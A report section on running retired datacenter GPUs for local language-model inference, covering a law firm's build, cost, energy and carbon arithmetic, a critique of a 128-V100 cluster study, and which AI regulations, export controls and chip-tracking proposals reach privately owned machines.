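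The twelve-card version cost $9,450, Downing reports, and it starts responding to long documents in about half the time it took before. The total may not include everything. The lawyer paid $2,400 for each of the first two four-card boards. At that price, three boards would come to $7,200, leaving $2,250 for the computer, the memory, the RTX 3090 and all the switches and cables. That is hardly enough for the memory alone at late-2026 prices. The lawyer may have bought some parts earlier at lower prices or taken them from other machines. The figure also leaves out working time, which is probably the largest cost for a trial lawyer.

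Electricity caused most of the reported trouble, including the crashes from a bad power supply mentioned earlier. The eight-card machine ran on two office circuits, and one power connector burned during construction, according to Tom's Hardware. A burned connector is a fire risk, so a firm that leaves such a machine running overnight should have an electrician check the wiring.

The practice still relies on online AI. The leading commercial models are still needed for 40% to 50% of its AI work, and the lawyer used Claude Code and Opus 5.5, both Anthropic products, to write the software around DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware calls that software a legal harness, meaning the workflows and checks that guide the model through a task. Using online AI to write this software can be safe because the code contains no client secrets, but only as long as the programming agent never gets access to the folders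 with client files. That condition is easy to overlook when someone asks the agent to find out why a document won't load.

The lawyer also owns two DGX Sparks and, before expanding to twelve cards, was planning a second server with another eight V100s. A firm with several lawyers would want a second machine because the failure of a single home-built server could stop everyone's work. It would also need a second person who understands the first server.

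### Other firms and rental hosts

Companies with more money tend to buy new hardware for the same purpose. *How and Why We Bought 4x DGX Sparks* (Ellis, 2026) explains why OpenFaaS Ltd, a small software firm, bought four DGX Sparks after first putting a new RTX 6000 Pro into service. One concern was that online providers may keep conversations for up to 30 days even after a customer opts out of their use for training. Ellis calls buying the third and fourth machines painful and hard to justify, but they let the firm run models too large for any single consumer GPU.

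Latham & Watkins, a much larger law firm with revenue of $8.3 billion in 2025, has bought Nvidia servers and adapts open-weight models on them. ServerNews' *Юристы Latham & Watkins закупились NVIDIA-серверами* (2026), citing the Financial Times, calls it the first known case of a large law firm doing so. Confidentiality is clearly a reason for both large and small practices to use local AI, but only the solo practice has done it with retired cards. Startups that run their business on such cards are about as hard to find as university labs that buy them. Quettaflop AI is one of the few firms with a published connection to a machine of this kind.

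An owner can also rent out idle cards through a marketplace such as Vast.ai, where strangers pay by the hour to run containers on them. It is unclear how many hosts offer retired cards this way or what they earn. Rents for old cards are probably low, judging by Pat's three-cent test.

Renting out the machine also conflicts with the main reason for owning it. A firm with client files shouldn't let strangers run programs on the same computer, even in containers. The renter takes a risk too, because the host controls the machine and could read the data on it. Nvidia first offered hardware protection against this with the H100, so someone who rents an older V100 from a stranger has to trust the owner.

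## Counting the cost, energy and carbon, from one card to a rack of 128

A machine that draws *P* watts while writing *g* tokens a second uses

$$e = \frac{P}{3.6\,g}$$

kilowatt-hours (kWh) per million tokens. At 600 watts and 100 tokens a second, that comes to 1.7 kWh and takes 2.8 hours. The electricity costs $0.28 at 17 cents per kWh. It costs $0.30 at 18.2 cents, the average American household price for 2026 according to EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), a forecast by the US government's energy statistics agency.

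The $1,042 machine with three V100s generates about 100 tokens a second with Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B. Its assumed power draw of 600 watts is probably high, because the three cards take turns. Hardware Haven's computer, with one V100 limited to 100 watts, used only 0.5 kWh (9 cents) per million tokens, though with a smaller model.

### When a home machine pays for itself

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to companies that host models. OpenRouter's *Qwen* (2026) listed the same Qwen model in April at $0.97 per million output tokens and $0.16 per million input tokens. Generating a million tokens at home therefore saves about $0.66. At that rate, the three V100s pay for themselves after 1.6 billion tokens, or six months of continuous generation.

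No one uses a machine around the clock, and it still draws electricity when idle. The mini PC with four cards idles at 60 watts, which adds up to 526 kWh and $96 if it is left on all year. Someone who gets 100 answers a day, each 500 tokens long, would pay OpenRouter about $18 a year for the output, nearly a fifth of the idle machine's electricity bill.

The table includes idle power and spreads the purchase price over three years. The second machine is a 32 GB V100 in a computer its owner already had. For this machine, the table uses Hardware Haven's power figures, Lon.TV's speed for a dense 27-billion-parameter model, and the June price from OpenRouter's *Qwen3.6 27B* (2026).

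| | Three 16 GB V100s, 35B mixture-of-experts model | One 32 GB V100, dense 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $1,042 | $800 |
| Power when writing | 600 W | 293 W |
| Power when idle | 60 W | 45 W |
| Speed | 100 tokens/s | 45 tokens/s |
| Electricity per million tokens | $0.30 | $0.33 |
| Hosted price per million output tokens | $0.97 | $2.00 |
| Writing needed to break even in three years | 4.9 hours a day | 3.3 hours a day |

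In 4.9 hours a day, the three V100s generate 1.75 million tokens, about as many words as a dozen novels. The dense model breaks even sooner because hosting companies charge twice as much for it. If the first machine drew only 300 watts, it would still have to generate text for four hours a day to break even, because the purchase price and idle power make up most of the owner's costs.

Reading prompts on the cards also saves money. A coding agent might read ten tokens for each one it writes. At that ratio, and at 1,100 prompt tokens a second, the three V100s would break even with 3.1 hours of work a day. The actual saving is probably smaller. OpenRouter notes that customers often pay well below the listed price because of discounts, including discounts for repeated input, and coding agents repeat a lot of input.

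Owners who report a quick payback often compare their machine with the price of renting a GPU rather than the price of buying tokens from a hosting company. That comparison is fair for someone who needs the whole machine, for example to fine-tune, but misleading for someone who only wants answers. The owner of the four P40s in Minnesota spent about $2,500. Amazon rents a machine with four T4s for $3.91 an hour, so at four hours a day the P40s would pay for themselves in about five months. But in four hours they generate only 400,000 tokens with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A hosting company would charge $0.40 for those at a dollar per million, and the electricity for the P40s costs $0.38 at the owner's low rate of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour.

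### Why hosted tokens are so cheap

Hosting companies share each reading of the model among many customers. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, works out how far this can go in the simplest case, with one GPU and short texts. The best number of requests to serve at once is

$$b^* = \frac{p\,C}{2B}$$

where *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, *C* is the GPU's arithmetic speed and *B* is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. Below that number, one more request costs almost nothing. Above it, everyone waits longer. With 16-bit parameters, *b\** is 139 for a V100 and 295 for an H100.

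A person chatting alone at home has a *b* of one, so each reading serves only that person. An office where eight people use the same V100 at once gets much more text per unit of electricity. A rack of old cards might compete with new ones in the same way, if it has enough requests to keep every card busy.

### The 128-card cluster

The best evidence on a rack of old cards comes from the DumpsterCluster, which Cao and colleagues built from used parts and ran for a year. It has 128 V100s, with 16 GB each, in 16 servers. Each server has two Xeon processors, 256 GB of memory and two boards of four cards joined by NVLink.

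The whole machine cost about $32,000 in 2024. Cao and colleagues estimate that a copy would have cost $22,000 in March 2026. The price of the GPUs fell from about $25,600 to $7,680 over that time, so the cost of everything else must have risen from roughly $6,400 to $14,300. Higher memory prices could explain much of that increase, since the 16 servers hold 4 TB of memory. At March 2026 prices, the GPUs would be about a third of the cost of a similar machine.

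The team wrote its own serving program in Rust. vLLM first divides each layer among the cards in a server, which requires fast links. The Rust program gives each card whole layers, down to one layer per card, so a 70-billion-parameter Llama model can run on a chain of 80 cards. The chain processes many requests at once, each on a different card.

In a long chain, the pauses add up if each card has to stop computing to send its result onward. The Rust program therefore leaves all transfers to the servers' processors, which fetch the next input while the GPU works on the current one. The links need to carry only about 3 GB per second.

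Erdil's analysis helps explain why this design is unusual. Running more complete copies of a model is normally better than splitting one copy across a chain of cards, except when memory is too small for an efficient setup, as it is with a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 GB cards.

The cluster had 58 incidents in its year of service. Resetting a PCIe connection solved 32 of them and a software-related reset solved 18. In the other eight, the team had to replace five processors, two network cards and one GPU.

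Cao and colleagues calculate an annual failure rate of 6.25% from the eight replacements, but the rate for the GPUs alone was 0.8%. That rate is imprecise because it rests on only one GPU failure, and the true figure could be as high as about 4%. It also covers only cards that had already passed a stress test. The study doesn't report how many cards failed that test, which is what someone buying a single card on eBay would most like to know.

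Handling an incident every six days is still a lot of work, so a lab has reason to use software that restarts the model automatically.

### Speed against newer cards

Cao and colleagues tested the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The "long prompts" test had 1,259 input tokens and at most 128 output tokens, and the "long answers" test had 199 input tokens and at most 1,024 output tokens. A third test used real chatbot conversations from the ShareGPT collection. The table gives tokens per second, with one newer GPU for the 8B model and eight for the 70B model.

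| Model and test | 128 V100s | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, long prompts | 223,936 | 12,451 | 29,343 | 62,651 |
| 8B, conversations | 21,504 | 4,551 | 9,312 | 43,911 |
| 8B, long answers | 8,128 | 5,919 | 11,506 | 26,037 |
| 70B, long prompts | 1,512 | 8,642 | 19,885 | 37,045 |
| 70B, conversations | 3,520 | 3,402 | 5,265 | 41,857 |
| 70B, long answers | 2,536 | 5,366 | 10,372 | 24,695 |

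The B200, Nvidia's data-center card after the H100, ran a much newer version of vLLM than the A100 and H100 did. That probably accounts for part of its lead over them.

The cluster beats a single B200 only when the 8B model is processing long prompts. When the same model is generating long answers, one H100 is faster than all 128 V100s. A group of four V100s generated 254 tokens a second. If the model's parameters were in 16-bit form, each card held 4 GB of them and could read its share 225 times a second. At that rate, the group generated little more than one token per reading, far below the V100's *b\** of 139. With better software, the same hardware could probably generate several times as much text.

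The abstract calls the cluster's throughput with the 70B model "competitive". That description is more accurate for real conversations, where the cluster matches eight A100s, than for long prompts. The published figure for long prompts is 1,512 tokens a second, 4% of what eight B200s achieve.

Throughput also doesn't measure how long each user waits, and Cao and colleagues don't report it. The 70B model takes 140 GB at 16 bits, and cards in a chain work one after another. A single answer therefore can't appear faster than 900 GB/s divided by 140 GB, or about six tokens a second, which is roughly reading speed.

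### Were the 128-card speeds measured?

All six speeds for the 128 cards are exact multiples of the speed for a small group. For the 8B model, the group had four cards, and 32 × 6,998 is 223,936. For the 70B model, the group had 16, and 8 × 189 is 1,512. Real measurements would be very unlikely to come out so evenly, so the team most likely measured one group and multiplied.

This method is reasonable, because separate copies of a model don't have to communicate, so 32 copies should be nearly 32 times as fast as one. But the text of the study gives a speedup of only 7.6 for the 8B model from four cards to 128. If that figure came from a real test, the cluster would process about 53,000 tokens a second on long prompts, fewer than a single B200. The figure may just as well be left over from an earlier draft.

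The multiplication also means the published 70B speeds come from chains of 16 cards, with about five layers on each card. The 80-card chain, the most original part of the design, has no separate result.

The figure of 1,512 tokens a second also looks wrong when the two models are compared. On long prompts, newer cards process the 8B model 12 to 14 times as fast as the 70B model, but for the V100 the ratio is 148. A likely explanation is that the V100s' 70B figure counts only output tokens, while the others count the prompt too. The prompt and answer together have about 11 times as many tokens as the answer alone, and correcting for that lowers the V100's ratio to 14. The cluster would then process about 16,400 tokens a second, which is 44% of the speed of eight B200s and much better than the study reports.

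### The missing electricity

The V100s' power use is the largest problem in the study. With American electricity, Cao and colleagues give operational emissions of 4.12 grams of CO₂ per million tokens for the 8B model on long prompts. Dividing by 393 grams per kWh gives the energy, and multiplying by the cluster's speed gives its power:

$$\frac{4.12}{393}\ \text{kWh} \times 0.2239\ \text{million tokens/s} \approx 8{,}450\ \text{W}$$

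That is 66 watts per card. The results for Chinese electricity imply 72, still less than a quarter of the V100's rated 300 watts.

The same calculation gives about 400 watts for an A100, 500 for an H100 and 700 for a B200. The V100 figure also has to cover more than the card, because the study's Appendix E counts the energy used by the whole server, plus 20% for cooling and other overheads. At full load, each server's two processors alone draw about 30 watts per GPU, which leaves very little for the V100 itself.

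Appendix E doesn't explain the gap, because it gives the formulas without any wattage, measured or assumed. The implied power is the same for both models and all the tests, although reading prompts should draw more power than writing responses, so it looks like a fixed number that the team entered. By the Chinese figures, a group of four V100s draws 287 watts in total, which is close to the rating of one V100. Perhaps someone used the power of a single card for a board of four.

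If each card and its share of the server and cooling use 287 watts, the cluster draws 37 kilowatts instead of nine. American industrial customers paid an average of 9.64 cents per kWh in August, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). At that price, electricity for a year of constant use would cost $31,000, nearly as much as the cluster itself cost in 2024 and well above the $22,000 price of a copy in March 2026.

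### What the corrections do to cost

The published costs also leave out most of the machine. Appendix B describes the 128-card cluster's price as a complete system cost, but the $7,680 used in the calculations covers only the GPUs. The B200 price covers a full server, while the A100 and H100 prices cover only used GPUs.

The next table applies the corrections to the long-prompt test. It assumes American electricity at the study's 12 cents per kWh and five years of constant use. All figures are per million tokens. The second column uses 287 watts per card and the full $22,000. The third also includes the prompt tokens that the 70B result seems to leave out. The V100 carbon figures include only emissions from electricity.

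| | V100s, published | V100s, power and price corrected | V100s, prompts counted too | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, cost | $0.0016 | $0.006 | $0.006 | $0.004 | $0.005 | $0.008 |
| 70B, cost | $0.24 | $0.90 | $0.08 | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.11 |
| 8B, carbon | 4.1 g | 18 g | 18 g | 3.4 g | 1.8 g | 1.2 g |
| 70B, carbon | 610 g | 2,650 g | 245 g | 38 g | 20 g | 15 g |

Cao and colleagues argue that V100s can be very profitable because the hosting company Together AI charges $0.88 per million tokens for a 70B model. If only the study's power and price figures are corrected, the cluster would lose money at that rate. If the token count is also wrong, correcting it would give the cluster a good profit. The study's conclusion about the 70B model therefore depends on whether the token count is right, which the team could clarify in one sentence.

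The counting problem doesn't affect the results for long answers, since most of their tokens are output. At Chinese electricity prices, the published three-year cost of running the 70B model is $0.07 per million tokens on V100s and $0.10 on A100s. Correcting the power and price raises the V100 figure to at least $0.25, so the V100s are no longer cheaper.

The used A100 is the better buy for a busy server. Cao and colleagues note that the 80 GB version is the cheapest choice for the 70B model over several years. They see this as support for buying second-hand, which it is, although the A100 is newer than the card they built with.

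However, waiting for A100s to become as cheap as V100s is risky. The study fits a curve to past prices and finds that they fall faster as a card ages. The curve would put the 40 GB A100 at about $720 in October 2026, but a Russian trade site valued it at $2,500 that month. The curve also gives about $715 for a V100 in May 2024, when the team paid $215.

V100s have an advantage when the machine is often idle, because their low price means less money is tied up in unused hardware. Constant use spreads the high price of a new card over as many tokens as possible, but few labs or small firms come close to that. With the corrected figures for the 8B model, V100s are cheaper than used A100s if the machine runs less than about half the time and is switched off otherwise.

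### How much each generation gains

Erdil calculates what the V100, A100 and H100 could each do under good conditions. The calculation accounts for arithmetic, memory bandwidth and delays between cards, and assumes rental prices of $0.42, $1.50 and $2.10 per hour. For an eight-bit version of Llama 3 70B, each new GPU generation produces about 25% more tokens per second for each user at the same cost per token, with half as many GPUs. The V100 is two generations older than the H100, so a V100 user would get about 64% of an H100 user's speed for the same money.

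| | V100 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest speed for one user (tokens/s) | 105 | 132 | 152 |
| GPUs needed for that speed | 102 | 32 | 24 |

This gap is much smaller than the cards' specifications suggest because old cards rent for less. The H100 has eight times the arithmetic speed of a V100 but rented for only five times as much. Rents fall as cards become less useful, which keeps their cost per token from rising far above that of newer cards.

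Electricity doesn't get cheaper in the same way. At 12 cents per kWh, a V100 that uses 287 watts costs about three cents an hour to power, which is 8% of the rent in Erdil's calculation. But someone who buys the card for $60 and runs it constantly for five years will spend far more on electricity than on the card. Cheap power therefore matters much more to an owner of old cards than to someone renting an H100.

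### Embodied and operational carbon

A GPU causes emissions in two ways. Making the chip, its memory and the server around it releases greenhouse gases before anyone switches the card on, and this is its embodied carbon. Generating the electricity it uses releases more, which is its operational carbon. For a job that takes time *t* and energy *E*, the usual formula is

$$C = E \cdot I + \frac{t}{L}\, M$$

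where *I* is the emissions per kWh of electricity, *M* is the embodied carbon and *L* is how long the hardware lasts.

Chip area and memory size give an estimate of *M*. Cao and colleagues estimate about 14 kg of CO₂ for a 16 GB V100, plus 19 kg for its one-eighth share of the server. A B200 comes to about 75 kg before its share of the server. These numbers are rough, since *GreenLLM* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimates 20 kg for the V100 card.

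The emissions from making a V100 and its share of the server are also small next to those from its electricity. At 287 watts and the American average of 393 grams per kWh, the card's electricity use matches its manufacturing emissions after 12 days of constant use. With Chinese wind power, at about 10 grams per kWh, this takes 16 months.

Conventions differ on whether the buyer of a used card should count its embodied carbon. One counts none, because the data center already caused those emissions and the card would otherwise be waste. The other spreads them over the card's second life. Cao and colleagues calculate the total both ways and find little difference for most kinds of electricity. Whether the used card replaces a new one matters more, because the purchase prevents no manufacturing if the buyer would otherwise have bought nothing.

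### Why clean electricity decides the result

An old card lowers total emissions when

$$(E_{\text{old}} - E_{\text{new}}) \cdot I < M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}$$

with energy and embodied carbon both counted per token. If the old card uses less energy, it usually wins on any grid, and the saving grows as electricity gets dirtier. If it uses more energy, it can win only where *I* is very small.

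The V100 cluster uses more energy than a B200. Even at the study's low power figure, it uses 0.0114 kWh per million tokens for the 8B model on long prompts, compared with 0.0031 for the B200. Making the B200 adds about 0.04 grams of carbon per million tokens, so the V100s would emit less only with electricity below about five grams per kWh, half of what Cao and colleagues assume for wind. At 287 watts per card, the limit falls to around one gram, and no ordinary grid is close to either limit.

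Running the cluster for a year at 37 kilowatts would produce about 126 tonnes of CO₂ on the American grid, 188 on the Chinese grid and three with wind power. With electricity that clean, the extra energy that old cards use adds too little CO₂ to matter.

This holds only if the clean electricity would otherwise go unused. Wind farms sometimes have to shut down turbines because the grid can't take their power, and Cao and colleagues suggest that old GPUs could use it. That suits cheap cards, because leaving them idle when the wind drops wastes little money. But if the cluster takes wind power that a town would have used, a coal or gas plant may have to supply the town.

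### Cases where old cards do use less energy

An old card with low power draw can use less energy than a newer one on light work. *Towards Sustainable Large Language Model Serving* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared a T4 from 2018 with an RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card from 2023, on Llama models with one, three and seven billion parameters. When each card handled one request at a time, the T4 used 28% less energy with the smallest model and 20% less with the largest, but about 40% more with the middle one. With more requests at once, the T4 used up to 2.9 times as much energy as the newer card.

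A big GPU wastes power on small jobs. The RTX 6000 Ada can draw 300 watts and the T4 only 70. When generating a single answer with the smallest model, the T4 was 9.5% slower than the RTX 6000 Ada but used 27% less energy per token.

That result doesn't carry over directly to a V100, which draws as much power as the newer card. Nguyen and colleagues also measured only the GPUs, but a slower card keeps the rest of the computer running longer. The T4 took 2.2 times as long with the seven-billion-parameter model, which could easily cancel out a 20% saving. Hardware Haven measured the whole computer and found that a V100 at factory settings generated 16% more tokens per joule than an RTX 3060. For one person at home, an old server card can therefore be as efficient as a gaming card.

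Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it is better to use old cards on clean grids and new cards on dirty ones. In Québec, where electricity causes 31 grams of emissions per kWh, manufacturing made up as much as 31% of the newer card's emissions. In the coal-heavy region around Utah and Wyoming, where electricity causes 647 grams per kWh, it made up at most 2%. They also find that a T4 in Québec has lower emissions than the newer card in California, but this mostly reflects the difference between the two grids.

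Shi and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result, with larger savings on dirtier grids. Their system, GreenLLM, adds an old T4 or V100 to a modern A100. In one setup, the A100 processes the prompt and the old card generates the response, but the whole key-value cache then has to cross the network, which can take more than 10 gigabits per second even at one prompt a second. In the other, the old card drafts tokens with a small model and the A100 checks them, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 65 to 434.

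GreenLLM measures each arrangement in advance and picks the one with the lowest emissions that still answers fast enough. Compared with the A100 alone, it cut carbon per token by up to 40.6% with Californian electricity and by up to 27.9% even on the very clean grid of northern Sweden.

The two papers' findings are consistent when energy use is considered. Shi and colleagues show that a pair of cards can lower emissions only if it uses less energy than the new card alone, because the second card always adds embodied carbon. A pair that saves energy cuts emissions more on a high-carbon grid, while old cards that waste energy, like the V100s in the cluster, raise emissions least where the grid is clean.

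Not all of the headline saving comes from reuse, though. When requests arrived more often, GreenLLM stopped using the old card and ran both the small and the large model on the A100. In the chatbot test, drafting on a T4 was best at one request per second, but by four per second the A100 alone did better. A lightly used A100 is also inefficient, so giving it more users might save as much as adding an old card. The power measurements again cover only the GPUs, although the old card sat in a second server with its own processor.

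For someone at home, most of the emissions come from the hours when the machine is idle. The three V100s emit about 650 grams of CO₂ per million tokens on average American electricity. At 50,000 tokens a day, that is 12 kg a year, while 60 watts of idle power adds just over 200 kg. A machine that sleeps until it gets a request, like the one with two MI50s that wakes in eight seconds, avoids most of the idle emissions.

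## Checking which rules and oversight reach a privately owned machine

Someone who builds one of these machines for private use normally never deals with an AI regulator. Most AI oversight applies to companies that develop models, sell access to them or rent out computing power, because there are few such companies and governments can find them. The owner of a few V100s usually does none of these things. Other rules depend on what people do with AI, and they apply whether the model runs in a data center or on a privately owned machine.

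### Accounts with model companies

A company that sells access to a model runs every request on computers it controls, so it can search prompts and answers for signs of misuse, compare them with an account's earlier activity and close the account. It can also fix a weak safeguard for all its customers at once. Companies do most of this under their own terms of use, which customers accept when they open an account.

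None of this happens when someone runs a downloaded model in llama.cpp, which doesn't report prompts to anyone. As AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains, the developer of an open-weight model is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once the files have spread. The model may still refuse harmful requests, but the refusals come from training, and further training can remove them.

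Many people who own such hardware keep their online accounts, though. The lawyer with twelve V100s still uses commercial models, and the companies behind them can monitor that use, but not what runs on the office's own hardware.

### Identity checks at cloud companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. The companies would secure their data centers, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules.

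Verification in this proposal has three parts: identity verification establishes who the customer is, workload classification determines whether a job is training a model or running one, and compute accounting adds up the arithmetic the job uses. A cloud company could do much of this without reading the customer's data, because it already knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long. The proposal deliberately leaves out small machines because it concentrates on the most capable models (frontier AI), whose developers need thousands of chips at once.

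The US Department of Commerce had already proposed something similar on 29 January 2024. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the proposal would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records, and tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

The rule appears to have stalled. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces it to two executive orders, a 2021 order on cyberattacks and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The 2021 order could still support identity checks, but the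 duty to report AI training would probably need a new legal basis.

The proposed KYC rule wouldn't have covered a private machine even if it had taken effect. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) gives the rule's definition of a cloud product, which begins with "a product or service offered to a consumer". Someone who runs a model on their own V100 isn't offering a product or service to a consumer. The most likely exception is an owner who rents out idle cards through a marketplace such as Vast.ai, because that is the kind of service the definition describes. Even then, the marketplace would have been the more natural place to check customers' identities, since it holds their accounts.

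### Training-compute thresholds

Regulators want to know about a dangerous model before it is released. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Lawmakers therefore use the total number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in FLOP, as a rough proxy for capability. Developers can estimate this number in advance, and models trained with more operations have generally been more capable.

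The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider, meaning whoever develops it and places it on the EU market, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the documentation duties.

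California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a higher threshold, covering developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish information about the model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

A machine with twelve V100s, running all year at an average of 30% of its rated speed, performs

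$$12 \times 1.25 \times 10^{14} \times 0.3 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

where the last factor on the left is the number of seconds in a year. The table shows how long that machine would take to reach each limit, and how long 128 V100s would take, the number in the cluster that Cao and colleagues built.

| Limit | FLOP | Twelve V100s | 128 V100s |
|---|---|---|---|
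| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 7 years | 8 months |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 700 years | 66 years |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 7,000 years | 660 years |

These times are underestimates because they ignore the slow links and small memories that make pretraining on such cards difficult. The EU's lower limit is the only one these cards could reach, and only if a rack of more than a hundred did nothing else for most of a year.

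The thresholds apply to training, however, and most owners only run models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take the twelve V100s 350 years. The owner in Minnesota runs that model on four P40s. OpenAI trained it, so any duties that come with the training belong to OpenAI. This is the main reason compute thresholds have so little effect on retired cards. They work well for finding the developers of large models, but they don't show regulators who runs those models after release.

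### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. If they can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

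The earlier example, fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens, takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which is 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6*ND* rule. A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, half a million times as much as the fine-tuning job. The twelve V100s would need 17 years to do that much computation.

The gap is much narrower for a small model. If the original training only just exceeded 10²³ FLOP, a third of that is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which would take 128 V100s about 80 days. A lab with a cluster of that size could become a provider by retraining a small model very heavily. Its duties would be light, because the Commission would ask it to document only its changes and the new training data.

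Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a firm may have duties even if its model never leaves the office. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights. A law practice that uses its model to draft briefs for clients could fit that description, but its fine-tuning is too small in scale to make it a provider.

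The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act, which it has had the power to do since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. All of these powers concern providers, and someone who downloads a model and runs it unchanged isn't a provider.

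### Export limits

The United States requires a license to send fast AI chips to China and some other countries, to slow the development of military and frontier AI there. The Commerce Department's October 2023 limits use two figures. Total processing performance (TPP) is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

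A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license whatever its density. Below that, a chip needs one if it has a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Without the density thresholds, a buyer could get the same computing power by combining several small chips that were each below the TPP limit.

| Card | TPP | Density | Above the 2023 limits? |
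|---|---|---|---|
| P40 | 376 | 0.8 | No |
| MI50 | 429 | 1.3 | No |
| V100 (module) | 2,000 | 2.5 | No |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Yes |

The V100 is fast enough for the density limit to apply, but its chip is so large that its density stays below 3.2. The A100 exceeds the main limit by 4%, and the limit applies to used cards as well as new ones. The seller of the 9,600-card cluster on eBay would need a license to ship it to China. As data centers retire more A100s, export law will therefore affect a part of the used market where it has had little effect until now.

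Whoever sends a card abroad is responsible for complying with U.S. export rules. A hobbyist in Ohio who buys a V100 from a Chinese dismantler is importing it, and these rules don't restrict owning or using a card. Sending a card to a sanctioned country or buyer can be illegal even if the card is below the performance limits. The U.S. government has also changed its chip rules several times since 2023, so anyone exporting used cards needs to check the current version.

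### Checking where chips are

Export licenses are hard to enforce once a chip has left the country, because the buyer can quietly resell it elsewhere. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require export-controlled chips to have a way of confirming their location.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. With servers in several cities, an exporter could notice that a chip sold to one country was answering from another. The exchange doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

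Retired cards fall outside such plans. The P40, V100 and MI50 are below the performance limits, so the bill's requirement wouldn't cover them. They also lack the protected keys used to verify the identity of recent chips, and their makers have little reason to write new firmware for them.

More ambitious versions would let inspectors check remotely what a chip is doing. Scher and colleagues, drawing on an earlier study, estimate that mechanisms able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop. They think fitting existing chips with them could take one to two years, provided that governments already know where the chips are. Governments don't know where to find cards that dismantlers have sold singly on eBay. If new chips get these mechanisms, buyers of retired cards would probably first encounter them in the 2030s.

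### Registering clusters

The proposal with the most direct consequences for retired cards is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training worldwide. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet.

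Under the draft, governments would have 120 days to find every large group of AI chips and move it into monitored facilities. They would register the chips' location, type, number and connections, and update the register every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, but those with smaller groups might have to house them in someone else's data center and use them remotely.

A group of chips is large if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in either computing speed or memory. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the speed threshold is 15,824 trillion. The memory threshold is 1,280 GB, the total on 16 H100s with 80 GB each. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or work on the same job.

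The combined speed of 128 V100s is 16.2 H100-equivalents, just over the limit. Their 2,048 GB of memory puts them far over it. A caption in the study by Cao and colleagues mentions two such sets of 128 cards, which would double both figures. The table shows how many cards of each type would exceed each limit.

| Card | H100-equivalents per card | Cards to exceed the speed limit | Cards to exceed the memory limit | Speed of that many cards, in H100-equivalents |
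|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 16 GB | 0.126 | 127 | 81 | 10.2 |
| V100 32 GB | 0.126 | 127 | 41 | 5.2 |
| MI50 32 GB | 0.027 | 591 | 41 | 1.1 |
| P40 | 0.024 | 674 | 54 | 1.3 |
| H100 80 GB | 1 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

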